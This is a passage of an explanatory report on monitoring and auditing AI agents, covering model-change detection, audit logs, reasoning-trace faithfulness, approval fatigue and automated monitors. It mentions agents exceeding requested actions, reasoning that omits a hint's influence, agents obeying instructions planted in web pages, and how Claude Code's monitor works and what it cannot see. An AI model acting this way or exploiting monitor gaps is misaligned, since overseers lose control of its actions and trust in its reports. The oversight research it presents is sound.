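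These figures cover only public information. A developer may have run tests without publishing them, and may tell paying customers more. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies made substantive comments. Many of the agents have changed since the end of 2025.

Sometimes no single company has all the information needed to document an automated system. HubSpot, for example, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. It cannot foresee every use of these agents, and the businesses have no way to inspect the underlying model, which comes from OpenAI. Even if HubSpot's documents are excellent, each business therefore has to write its own description of the finished agent and test it.

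Documents about the models have gaps too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and the selection of companies, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

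A high score would not necessarily help an operator, who would find a list of known failures more useful than a figure on energy use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards (the equivalent documents for single models) on the sharing site Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and test scores, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's outputs.

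*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticises most system cards for describing the model but not the parts around it, such as access controls, logging and usage limits. It recommends "living" cards that record updates and fixed faults across releases. Operators could use such a card to decide which of their own tests to repeat after an update.

### Models that change without notice

A supplier can also change a model while the operator's code and settings stay the same. A drift check on the operator's machines will not detect this, because the model runs on the supplier's machines.

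Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to look for such changes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the answer. They sent the letter "x" every hour and asked for one token back. These logarithms fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged 24 readings for each token and compared them with the next 24. They suspected a change only if the difference was large and far outside the service's usual variation. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

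The researchers monitored 189 services from 10 suppliers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, a little under one change per service per year. All but three involved models whose weights are public, so customers might expect to get exactly the published model. The researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

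Most suppliers do not return these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that uses only the model's answers. It relies on inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. If the model gives tokens A and B the scores a and b, and no other token comes close, the probability that it chooses A is

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

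T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. When tokens A and B have equal scores, the model chooses each half the time. Suppose an update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A rises only to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and the model almost never chooses B.

The researchers used up to five such inputs for each service and asked for three answers to each. An unchanged model that chooses evenly between two tokens will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases, and will do so on all five inputs about once in a thousand checks (0.25⁵). With hourly checks, this would happen about nine times a year, so an operator should wait to see whether an apparent change lasts.

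In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, Chauvin and colleagues found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model. An operator who read the notice would have known about the change, but the operator's own settings would still have shown the old model's name.

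Neither method can identify what changed or whether the change matters for a particular task. A new processor in the supplier's data centre could set off the alarm, though infrastructure changes can matter too. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. After an alarm, the operator should repeat the tests behind the agent's description. If the results differ, the description is out of date, even though nobody in the organisation has changed anything.

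### Code that people no longer read

Operators also face faster change inside their own organisations, where AI now writes much of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output of pull requests (proposed code changes). The company reached that goal in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of its pull requests.

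The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

People commented on roughly 1.7 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. An operator at this company can no longer assume that a colleague has read the code behind a given behaviour.

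The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, and after merging AI-written code, engineers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also did not test what the engineers understood, and some may have learned more from trying out a change than from reading it. The company gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, so other companies may see smaller effects.

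When people read less of the code, descriptions of its behaviour become more important and harder to trust. An AI model can write a description along with the code, but both may contain the same mistake if the model has misunderstood the task, so the description still needs a prediction test.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The inventory is a convenient place to track that code, since each entry can list the version a person last read and the version running now.

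## Recording what the automation did

A description of an automated system covers what it does in general, but someone who wants to know what it did on a particular occasion needs a record from that time. The record has to make sense to a person who has never seen the system, since its reader may be an auditor or a new engineer.

### A record that a stranger can use

In the travel assistant example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent bought a contractor a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Suppose the contractor lives in Brisbane, the head office is in Melbourne, and a travel clerk has to approve each purchase. The table lists each field in a complete record of the purchase, with the question nobody could answer if that field were missing.

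| Field | Entry | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 November 2026, 04:32:07 UTC | Did the agent buy the ticket before or after that day's change to the travel policy? |
| Component | Booking agent, copy 3 | Which of the running copies bought it? |
| Version | Agent settings 4.2, model release of 1 September | Which instructions and model led to the choice, and are they still in use? |
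| Input | Request for a trip to Sydney, 16 to 18 November, with no departure city | Was the wrong city in the request, or did the agent add it? |
| Action | Buy a business-class ticket from Melbourne to Sydney for $1,240 | What exactly did the agent ask the airline for? |
| Result | Airline issued the ticket and charged the company card | Did the purchase go through? |
| Identity | The booking agent's own account, acting for contractor 5512 | Which account acted, and for whom? |
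| Authority | Travel rule 7: tickets up to $1,500, with approval | Was the agent allowed to buy it? |
| Approval | R. Chen, travel desk, 04:31:50, after seeing the destination, dates and price | Who agreed to the purchase, and what did they know? |
| Shared identifier | Task 81c4, step 5, started by step 3 | What led to the purchase, and what followed from it? |

The approval entry shows that the clerk never saw the departure city and so could not have caught the mistake. If the clerk had given approval aloud, there might be no entry. SNAFUcatchers found chat messages especially useful for reconstructing how engineers had responded to a failure, whereas nobody routinely recorded their face-to-face conversations.

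An identity entry is only useful if it leads to a responsible person. Reid and colleagues describe three ways to lose that link: several people share the agent's login, the agent serves several people without recording which one, or nobody has connected the agent's ID to an owner. They recommend giving every running copy its own ID and a named owner.

When an agent buys an airline ticket, the software that carries out the purchase should write the record, because the agent's statement that it bought the ticket may be false. The software should write one entry just before the purchase and another just after. If it crashes in between, investigators will see the first entry without the second and know to ask the airline whether the purchase went through.

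### Logs, metrics and traces

The purchase record is one entry in a log. A metric is a number that summarises many events, such as tickets bought per hour. If that rate jumps from 40 to 400, an operator knows something has changed, but not which tickets are wrong. A trace links all the log records of one task, even across components.

Components have to pass identifiers to one another to make this possible. In the travel example, the chatbot gives the task the identifier 81c4 and records its own work as step 1. Its web search for the conference dates is step 2, with step 1 as the parent. The chatbot's request to the booking agent includes the task identifier and the chatbot's step number, so the agent can record its own work as step 3, also with step 1 as the parent. The agent's flight search and purchase are steps 4 and 5, both with step 3 as the parent. (Real systems use long random codes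 for the steps, so that components don't have to coordinate their numbering.) All the components send their records to a central store, which gathers everything marked 81c4 and uses the parents to arrange the steps in a tree.

Timestamps alone would be less reliable for ordering events, because computers' clocks differ. If the payment computer's clock is two seconds slow, the charge may appear to come before the purchase request.

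If the chatbot failed to pass on the identifier, the purchase would still be recorded, but as a separate task with no apparent cause. Some steps may be missing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that a trace covers only the steps that someone has set up software to record. For example, many companies send all their calls to AI models through a single program called a gateway, which can record those calls but not what an agent does with files on its own machine.

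### Open standards for AI agents

Companies often combine components from several suppliers, and assembling a trace is much easier if the components all use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for logs, metrics and traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines field names for an agent's records, including the agent's ID and version, the conversation ID, and any error. It has separate fields for the model the operator requested and the model that answered. If the supplier reports the second name correctly, comparing the two could reveal that it redirected requests to another model, as Together AI did.

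The April 2026 version has no field for who approved an action or what authority the agent had, so operators have to add these themselves. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that separate audit-trail systems record identity, authorisation and delegation.

The standard is also unfinished. According to Wang, the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still labelled them as in development, and had made no official release there by 21 August. Field names have changed too. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in each version, including one that replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". An operator who searches for the old name will miss every record that uses the new one. Groves (2026) warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that in such cases the operator sees a zero instead of an error, and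 may conclude that nothing happened.

Products that display traces can also be stricter than the standard. Honeycomb, a monitoring service, requires a conversation ID on every step of a conversation, while OpenTelemetry requires one only when it is available. Records that follow the standard can therefore be impossible to group by conversation. Operators should write down which version of the standard they use, and test their setup by running a task with a known number of steps and checking that they all appear in one trace.

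### How much to record and how long to keep it

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, with 20 steps in each. Each step needs one kilobyte for the basic fields and adds two kilobytes of new text. The software usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step, and OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds all of it, so the record of step 20 repeats the text of the previous 19. The text for one task comes to 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 kilobytes, although only 40 kilobytes of it is new.

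| What the operator stores | Per task | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fields only | 20 KB | 200 MB | 73 GB |
| Basic fields and new text | 60 KB | 600 MB | 219 GB |
| Basic fields and the whole conversation at each step | 440 KB | 4.4 GB | 1.6 TB |

Storing each piece of text once and referring back to it saves about 86% of the space with no loss of information. Many operators also save space by keeping only a random sample of traces. This works well for estimating averages but badly for investigating rare events. If an agent makes three wrong purchases in a year and the operator keeps 1% of traces, the chance that the operator has a trace of any of them is about 3% (1 − 0.99³).

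An operator can choose which traces to keep when a task starts or when it ends. Choosing at the start uses fewer computing resources, and OpenTelemetry's conventions specify that software should supply certain fields early to inform this choice, such as the type of operation and the model's name. But nobody knows at the start which tasks will go wrong. Choosing at the end lets the operator keep the traces of tasks that did, but the system has to hold every record until the task finishes.

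A sensible policy is to keep records of every action that changes something and every task with an error, and a sample of the rest. Actions that change something also deserve the most attention because less is known about how safely agents perform them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agents that help run networks and computer systems, found fairly strong evidence about agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence about agents that change settings.

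Laws set minimum retention periods for some records, but operators should also consider how long a fault can stay hidden. The weaknesses in the STELLA cases had existed for weeks or months, and Knight Capital moved the counter in its trading software seven years before the failure. Keeping full text for a few months and the basic fields for several years is a reasonable compromise, as long as someone can suspend deletion when an incident begins. Operators also have to keep old versions of the agent's settings, because an entry such as "settings 4.2" is useless if nobody can look up what those settings were.

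### Private data and tampering

The text in an agent's records often includes personal information. OpenTelemetry makes recording this text optional and warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive data. Wang advises operators to settle some questions before they turn on text recording, including what to filter out, where the records may go and who can read them.

Leaving all the text out of the record would protect the contractor's privacy, but investigators could not tell whether the request had named a departure city. If the chatbot sends its request as a form, the operator can record that the departure field was empty without keeping the whole conversation.

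Investigators also need to know whether anyone has altered the records. A hash chain, in which the hash of each record depends on the hash of the one before, can make changes detectable. The table shows a toy version for three ticket purchases. Each hash is 7 times the previous hash (starting from 0) plus the price, with only the last three digits kept.

| Record | Price | Calculation | Hash | Hash if someone changes the second price to $640 |
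|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $310 | 7 × 0 + 310 = 310 | 310 | 310 |
| 2 | $1,240 | 7 × 310 + 1,240 = 3,410 | 410 | 810 |
| 3 | $275 | 7 × 410 + 275 = 3,145 | 145 | 945 |

Changing the second price changes every hash from that point on. Someone who controls the log could recalculate them all, so the operator should regularly send the latest hash to someone who doesn't report to whoever controls the log, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor has 145 on file and the log now shows 945 for the same entry, someone has changed the log.

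The toy version can easily miss a change, since a price of $2,240 would give the same second hash as $1,240. Real systems apply a function such as SHA-256 to the whole record, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash. But even a perfect chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start.

A hash chain can also make it harder to delete personal data, because removing text from a record breaks the chain. Operators can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. They should add a random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value when they delete the text. Otherwise, someone could work out a short entry, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, lists trustworthy traces and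 privacy-aware audit systems among the field's open problems.

### The audit trail that stalled a server

Recording can also interfere with the system, as one company in the STELLA workshop found when its main server became extremely slow. The company had installed a program called snoopy on the server to record every command engineers typed, so that it would have an audit trail for compliance and a timeline for reviewing incidents.

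Snoopy intercepted each command and wrote it to the server's log, and another program, Logstash, then processed the log records. When Logstash began accepting records only occasionally, unsent records filled a buffer on the main server and logging stalled. Every command then hung until snoopy's attempt to log it timed out, so even "ls", which just lists the files in a folder, took minutes.

The engineers found nothing unusual in the servers or the network. They switched to a backup server, which seemed to solve the problem until that server slowed down too, and they began preparing for a major outage. They didn't consider a downstream cause until late in the response. They then stopped Logstash, and the main server finished starting up.

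Because snoopy had stopped writing to the log, the audit trail probably lacked many of the commands engineers typed during the emergency, the ones reviewers would most want to see.

According to SNAFUcatchers, the Logstash fault would not normally have had such an effect without snoopy. Recording the engineers' commands had made them depend on Logstash, which had nothing to do with running them. Any recording tool can create such a dependency if the system has to wait for it.

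Operators need to decide in advance what the system should do when it cannot write a record. It can wait, which keeps the record complete but stops work, or carry on and leave a gap in the record. Waiting may be right for a large payment, but not for a command that an engineer needs in order to diagnose a fault.

If the machine writes records to its own disk first and a separate program forwards them, the operator has more time to fix a logging outage. At 4.4 gigabytes a day, a 100-gigabyte disk would take about 22 days to fill. Numbering the records makes any gap visible, since a jump from 1,038 to 1,041 means two are missing. An operator can test the arrangement by stopping the logging service on a test server and timing an ordinary command to see whether it slows down.

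### When complete logs are still unreadable

The agent in the volume estimate produces 400 megabytes of new text a day, or about 67 million words at six bytes a word. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so reading each day's output would take more than 500 people. Search tools help only if the reader knows what to look for.

When several agents are involved, a reader can understand every entry in a short set of logs and still not know what happened overall. In the travel example, the chatbot's log contains an accurate request, and the booking agent's log contains a plausible purchase. The mistake appears only when someone compares the two and notices that the departure city in the purchase was not in the request.

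Reid and colleagues trace two causes of this problem to record-keeping. The chain of records may be incomplete, or it may be complete but make the decisive step hard to identify. The second is harder to fix because adding records can make it worse. Their more useful suggestion is to record how each agent interpreted what it received. An entry such as "departure city: Melbourne, assumed from head office" would have shown where the mistake was. They also recommend a short, readable summary of every handoff between agents, listing the sender, the receiver, the task and its purpose.

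Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. In the AI Village, the false belief that a list of 93 contacts existed spread through an empty file in a shared folder. A log of the agents' messages would not show this, so the record also has to include who created each shared file and on what evidence.

When agents belong to different organisations, each organisation usually holds only its own part of the record. If the airline also used an agent, the travel company could prove what it sent but not how the airline's agent handled it. The companies would have to agree beforehand to use the same task identifiers and to share records after a failure.

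Operators can test whether their records are good enough by asking someone who was not involved in a completed task to reconstruct it. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how accurate the account is, how long it takes, which handoffs the person misses and how confident they are. It makes sense to include some tasks that went wrong for a known reason, because a successful task is easier to explain.

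### Reasoning traces as evidence

The purchase record shows that the booking agent added the departure city, but not why. If the supplier makes the agent's reasoning trace available, it might contain a line about travellers usually leaving from the head office, which would give an investigator a specific explanation to check.

The trace may not be the real explanation, though. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when something in the prompt affects the answer directly. Unfaithful reasoning may look plausible without representing how the model reached its answer.

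There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning often affects what the model does. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models included an expected element in more than 99% of their answers. After the researchers inserted a hint into the reasoning, two Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 26% or 44%, depending on the hint. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for agents. When the researchers gave an agent the reasoning from a different history, its next action followed that reasoning instead of its own history.

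However, reasoning that affects an answer can leave out something important. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or supposedly leaked information. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

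| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found a mention of the hint in about 33% of cases. Reading the reasoning too would have raised this to about 88%. This is a strong argument for keeping reasoning traces, but the benefit depends on the model. The share of cases where a mention appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

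The 11.8% is not a general rate at which reasoning traces omit what mattered. A keyword search misses paraphrases, and it counts a mention of the hint even if the model didn't give it as its reason. Some of the wrong answers may also have been mistakes unrelated to the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which also tested 12 models, warns that results may differ for open-ended work such as writing code, which is closer to what many agents do.

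*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but often failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. An action that matches the stated decision therefore doesn't show that the decision made sense.

Good evidence in the record also doesn't show that the agent used it. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), some agents still acted when the researchers withheld the information that should have determined their decision. If the booking agent had looked up the contractor's address before buying the ticket, the log would show the lookup, but not whether the address influenced the agent's choice.

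An investigator can test a suspected cause by repeating the task with only that one thing changed. For the wrong ticket, the investigator would restore the recorded version of the agent in a test system with no access to real payments, then send it the recorded request 30 times unchanged and 30 times with the head office listed as Perth. If the agent mostly chooses Melbourne in the first set and Perth in the second, the head office's location probably caused the mistake, whether or not the reasoning trace mentioned it.

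## Monitoring and reviewing automation in daily work

A good record lets an investigator explain afterwards why the automation bought the wrong ticket, but an operator would rather stop the purchase, or at least discover the mistake the same day. To do so, the operator can monitor the automation's actions or their outcomes, approve steps in advance, or review the finished work.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
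|---|---|---|
| Watch actions | A wrong step, early enough to stop it | Steps that happen too fast, or while the operator is looking away |
| Watch outcomes | Harm from any cause, including causes nobody thought of | Harm that appears late or doesn't affect anything the operator measures |
| Approve steps in advance | A harmful step that the operator recognises | Harm from several steps that each look safe, and requests people approve without reading |
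| Review finished work | Mistakes visible in the result | Side effects elsewhere, and damage nobody can undo |

In the travel example, the clerk approved the ticket without seeing that the departure city was wrong. The agent bought it 17 seconds later, so someone watching live would have had little time to notice the mistake. One $1,240 ticket would hardly show on a chart of the company's travel spending. A colleague who compared the finished booking with the contractor's address would have caught the mistake, perhaps in time to change the ticket.

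Approval in advance is most valuable for actions that can't be undone, which seem to be a small minority. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude models to assess nearly a million actions that customers' software took through Claude. The models classified only 0.8% of these actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible.

### What a display should show

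An operator needs to see at a glance what the automation is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. The display should also point out recent changes that nobody requested. For the booking agent, it might look like this:

| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Current state | Flight chosen, ticket not yet bought |
| Goal | Trip to Sydney, 16 to 18 November, for up to $1,500 |
| Next step | Buy a business-class ticket from Melbourne |
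| Recent changes nobody requested | Departure city set to Melbourne, assumed from head office |

An unrequested change should stay on the display until the operator has seen it. The MD-88 captain in Rushby's example had a tenth of a second to notice that the autopilot had changed mode.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people overseeing an agent have to keep track of its goals, current state and earlier actions, and that existing interfaces don't help them do it. It is a position paper, so it does not test a better display.

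Showing operators everything would not ensure that they read it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about oversight, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or skim an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. But 57.9% wanted lasting records of what agents do, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what agents access. A short display with a link to the full log would give operators less to read and still let them check the details.

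The display, like the log, should take its information from the systems the agent acts on, such as the airline's booking system. In the survey, 62.6% of respondents said they had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

Approval prompts ask a person for permission before an agent acts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also show whether an action can be undone, and how.

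### How 17 developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The researchers identified four kinds of oversight work:

- **A priori control.** Before assigning a task, developers set limits and write standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had barely touched the default settings.
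- **Co-planning.** Developers draft a plan with the agent and divide the task into small pieces. Some write the most important piece of code themselves. They found it hard to know how much detail the agent needed.
- **Real-time monitoring.** Developers follow the agent's actions or reasoning as it works, and step in if necessary.
- **Post hoc review.** Developers read the changes, run tests or ask another AI model to judge the result. They talked about this more than any other kind of oversight.

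Most of the developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the others only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers rarely monitored the agent in real time because they assigned it small tasks and could wait for the result.

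Reviewing the result was hard too. Developers found an agent's code slower to read than their own, and after each correction they had to read it again in case the agent had changed something else. One spent quite some time working out how to make a very small change, such as to a font size. To save effort, the developers used four shortcuts:

- **They trusted the agent's plan as an account of its work.** If the plan looked right, they assumed that the agent had followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between."
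- **They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.** One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code at all.
- **They skimmed.** They glanced over the code, the agent's reasons and its summary of the changes, expecting any problem to stand out.
- **They trusted the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same request and was more confident when they agreed.

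Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that is too fast and too complex to check fully. They did not measure how many mistakes each shortcut lets through, but each has a likely way of failing. Reading a plan can't reveal that the agent departed from it. Tests cover only what their author thought of, and sometimes the agent wrote them. Developers who trust the agent in areas they don't know well check least where their mental model is weakest. When two agents agree, both may have made the same mistake.

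The sample is small and unusual. Developers at other companies were reluctant to discuss confidential work, so 12 of the 17 participants came from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Most participants worked at well-funded companies where the cost of AI hardly mattered. The researchers also asked what people did before, during and after an agent's work, and these questions helped produce the four categories.

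The interviews are also old for this field. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Waiting for the result is riskier when a task takes that long.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, which is a year newer, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during a task, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits in advance, and 40.2% let agents run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers. The 69.2% figure is compatible with Dhanorkar and colleagues' findings, because someone can interrupt an agent after a glance without following its work continuously.

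### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop paying attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. This difference is stronger evidence of carelessness, although many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous.

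Anthropic also tested attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

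The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Real users may therefore do better than 13.6%. But the drop during sessions is consistent with fatigue, and surveys also suggest many people pay little attention. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with 16 participants, three read the prompts carefully, and 13 had used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

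Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both.

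People oversee agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people new to Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when needed.

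That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). This shows that they pay attention to the quality of the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

Setting rules in advance may not help if people avoid committing to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant for a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action. A second saw only the actions that an automated check referred to them. A third began by setting rules, choosing "allow",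 "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money.

People who had to decide on each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, while those who wrote rules blocked only about 40%. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan did not assign everyone to the groups at random. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless and might have been welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved.

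### Asking less often

If a company's agents produce 2,000 approval requests a day, a clerk who spends 15 seconds on each would need 8 hours and 20 minutes to answer them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the clerk would see ten harmful requests in a five-day week. A clerk who misses 30% of them would approve three a week, and one who misses them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers would approve between eight and nine.

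The company could prompt the clerk only about actions that change something. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its actions. If the proportion were the same at the hypothetical company, 62 of the 2,000 daily prompts would remain (3.1%). The clerk could spend two minutes on each and finish in just over two hours.

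The saving depends on the agent's job, because an agent that investigates alarms mostly reads, while one that books travel or edits files makes more changes. Someone also has to sort the actions correctly. When Yan had a language model classify tools by what they do, a rule forbidding one type of action would not have stopped 14% of the tools it should have.

Reading can also do harm. Two of the unrequested actions in Yan's experiment were reading bank transactions and private messages, and no later step can undo the loss of privacy. An agent can leak data just by opening a web page, since the website receives any password contained in the address. Web pages and files may also contain an attacker's instructions, which the agent may follow.

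In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Many people may therefore overlook the risks of read-only access. A better rule would let an agent read freely within a named set of files and ask before it reads anything private or contacts an unfamiliar website.

Restricting what the agent can reach also reduces the number of approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. This works only if someone has set the boundary correctly. Approving a whole plan also reduces prompts, and people seem to examine plans more closely, but the operator then needs another way to check whether the agent followed it.

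### Independent checks on outcomes

An outcome check compares a result with what should have happened, without relying on the automation's own reports. At Knight Capital, a program that compared the shares SMARS traded with the shares customers had ordered could have raised an alarm within minutes, even if nobody remembered Power Peg. The travel company could take each day's tickets from the airline's bill and compare the departure cities with the travellers' home addresses.

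Some services use synthetic probes, programs that imitate a customer and raise an alarm if they don't get a proper response. Somarouthu's team has such alarms. A probe tests everything between the customer and the result, and it can catch failures at night, when few real customers would notice them.

An outcome check can show that something is wrong without showing why. One alarm on Somarouthu's team seemed to mean that an AI model was short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error with the servers that had handled it and found that 96.5% came from two isolated groups of servers. Its reports link every claim to the query that produced it, so an engineer can check such a finding without repeating the investigation.

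The alarm should share as few parts as possible with the system it monitors. In the Apache case, some of the monitoring tools failed along with the servers. An independent alarm runs on separate servers, uses its own network connection and login, and alerts the engineer through a channel that the main system does not use.

Monitoring also needs data separate from what the automation uses. If the script that adds and removes web servers treated missing data as a sign of idle servers, it could remove servers that were still busy. An alarm using the same data would make the same mistake, but a probe that measures page load times would detect the resulting slowdown.

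An alarm may be silent because nothing is wrong or because the alarm itself has failed. Operators can tell which if the alarm sends a signal every minute to a second system that alerts someone when the signals stop. They should also occasionally break a test copy of the main system to check whether the resulting alert reaches the engineer's phone.

Outcome checks are more useful when a program can act on them. Bilal and colleagues recommend applying an agent's change to a small part of a system first and setting conditions for undoing it. For example, a program could send 5% of a website's traffic to a new version, watch the response times for ten minutes, and switch back if they get worse. The agent should not be able to bypass these checks.

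None of this would reveal that an agent had copied a customer list to an outside website, because the service would keep running normally. Catching that requires examining the agent's actions.

### Automated monitors

An automated monitor examines actions an agent proposes and allows or blocks them. Anthropic's engineering post describes the one in Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, subject to any rules the user has set. An AI model checks most other actions in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same information more carefully.

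The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to allow something dangerous. But without those explanations, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

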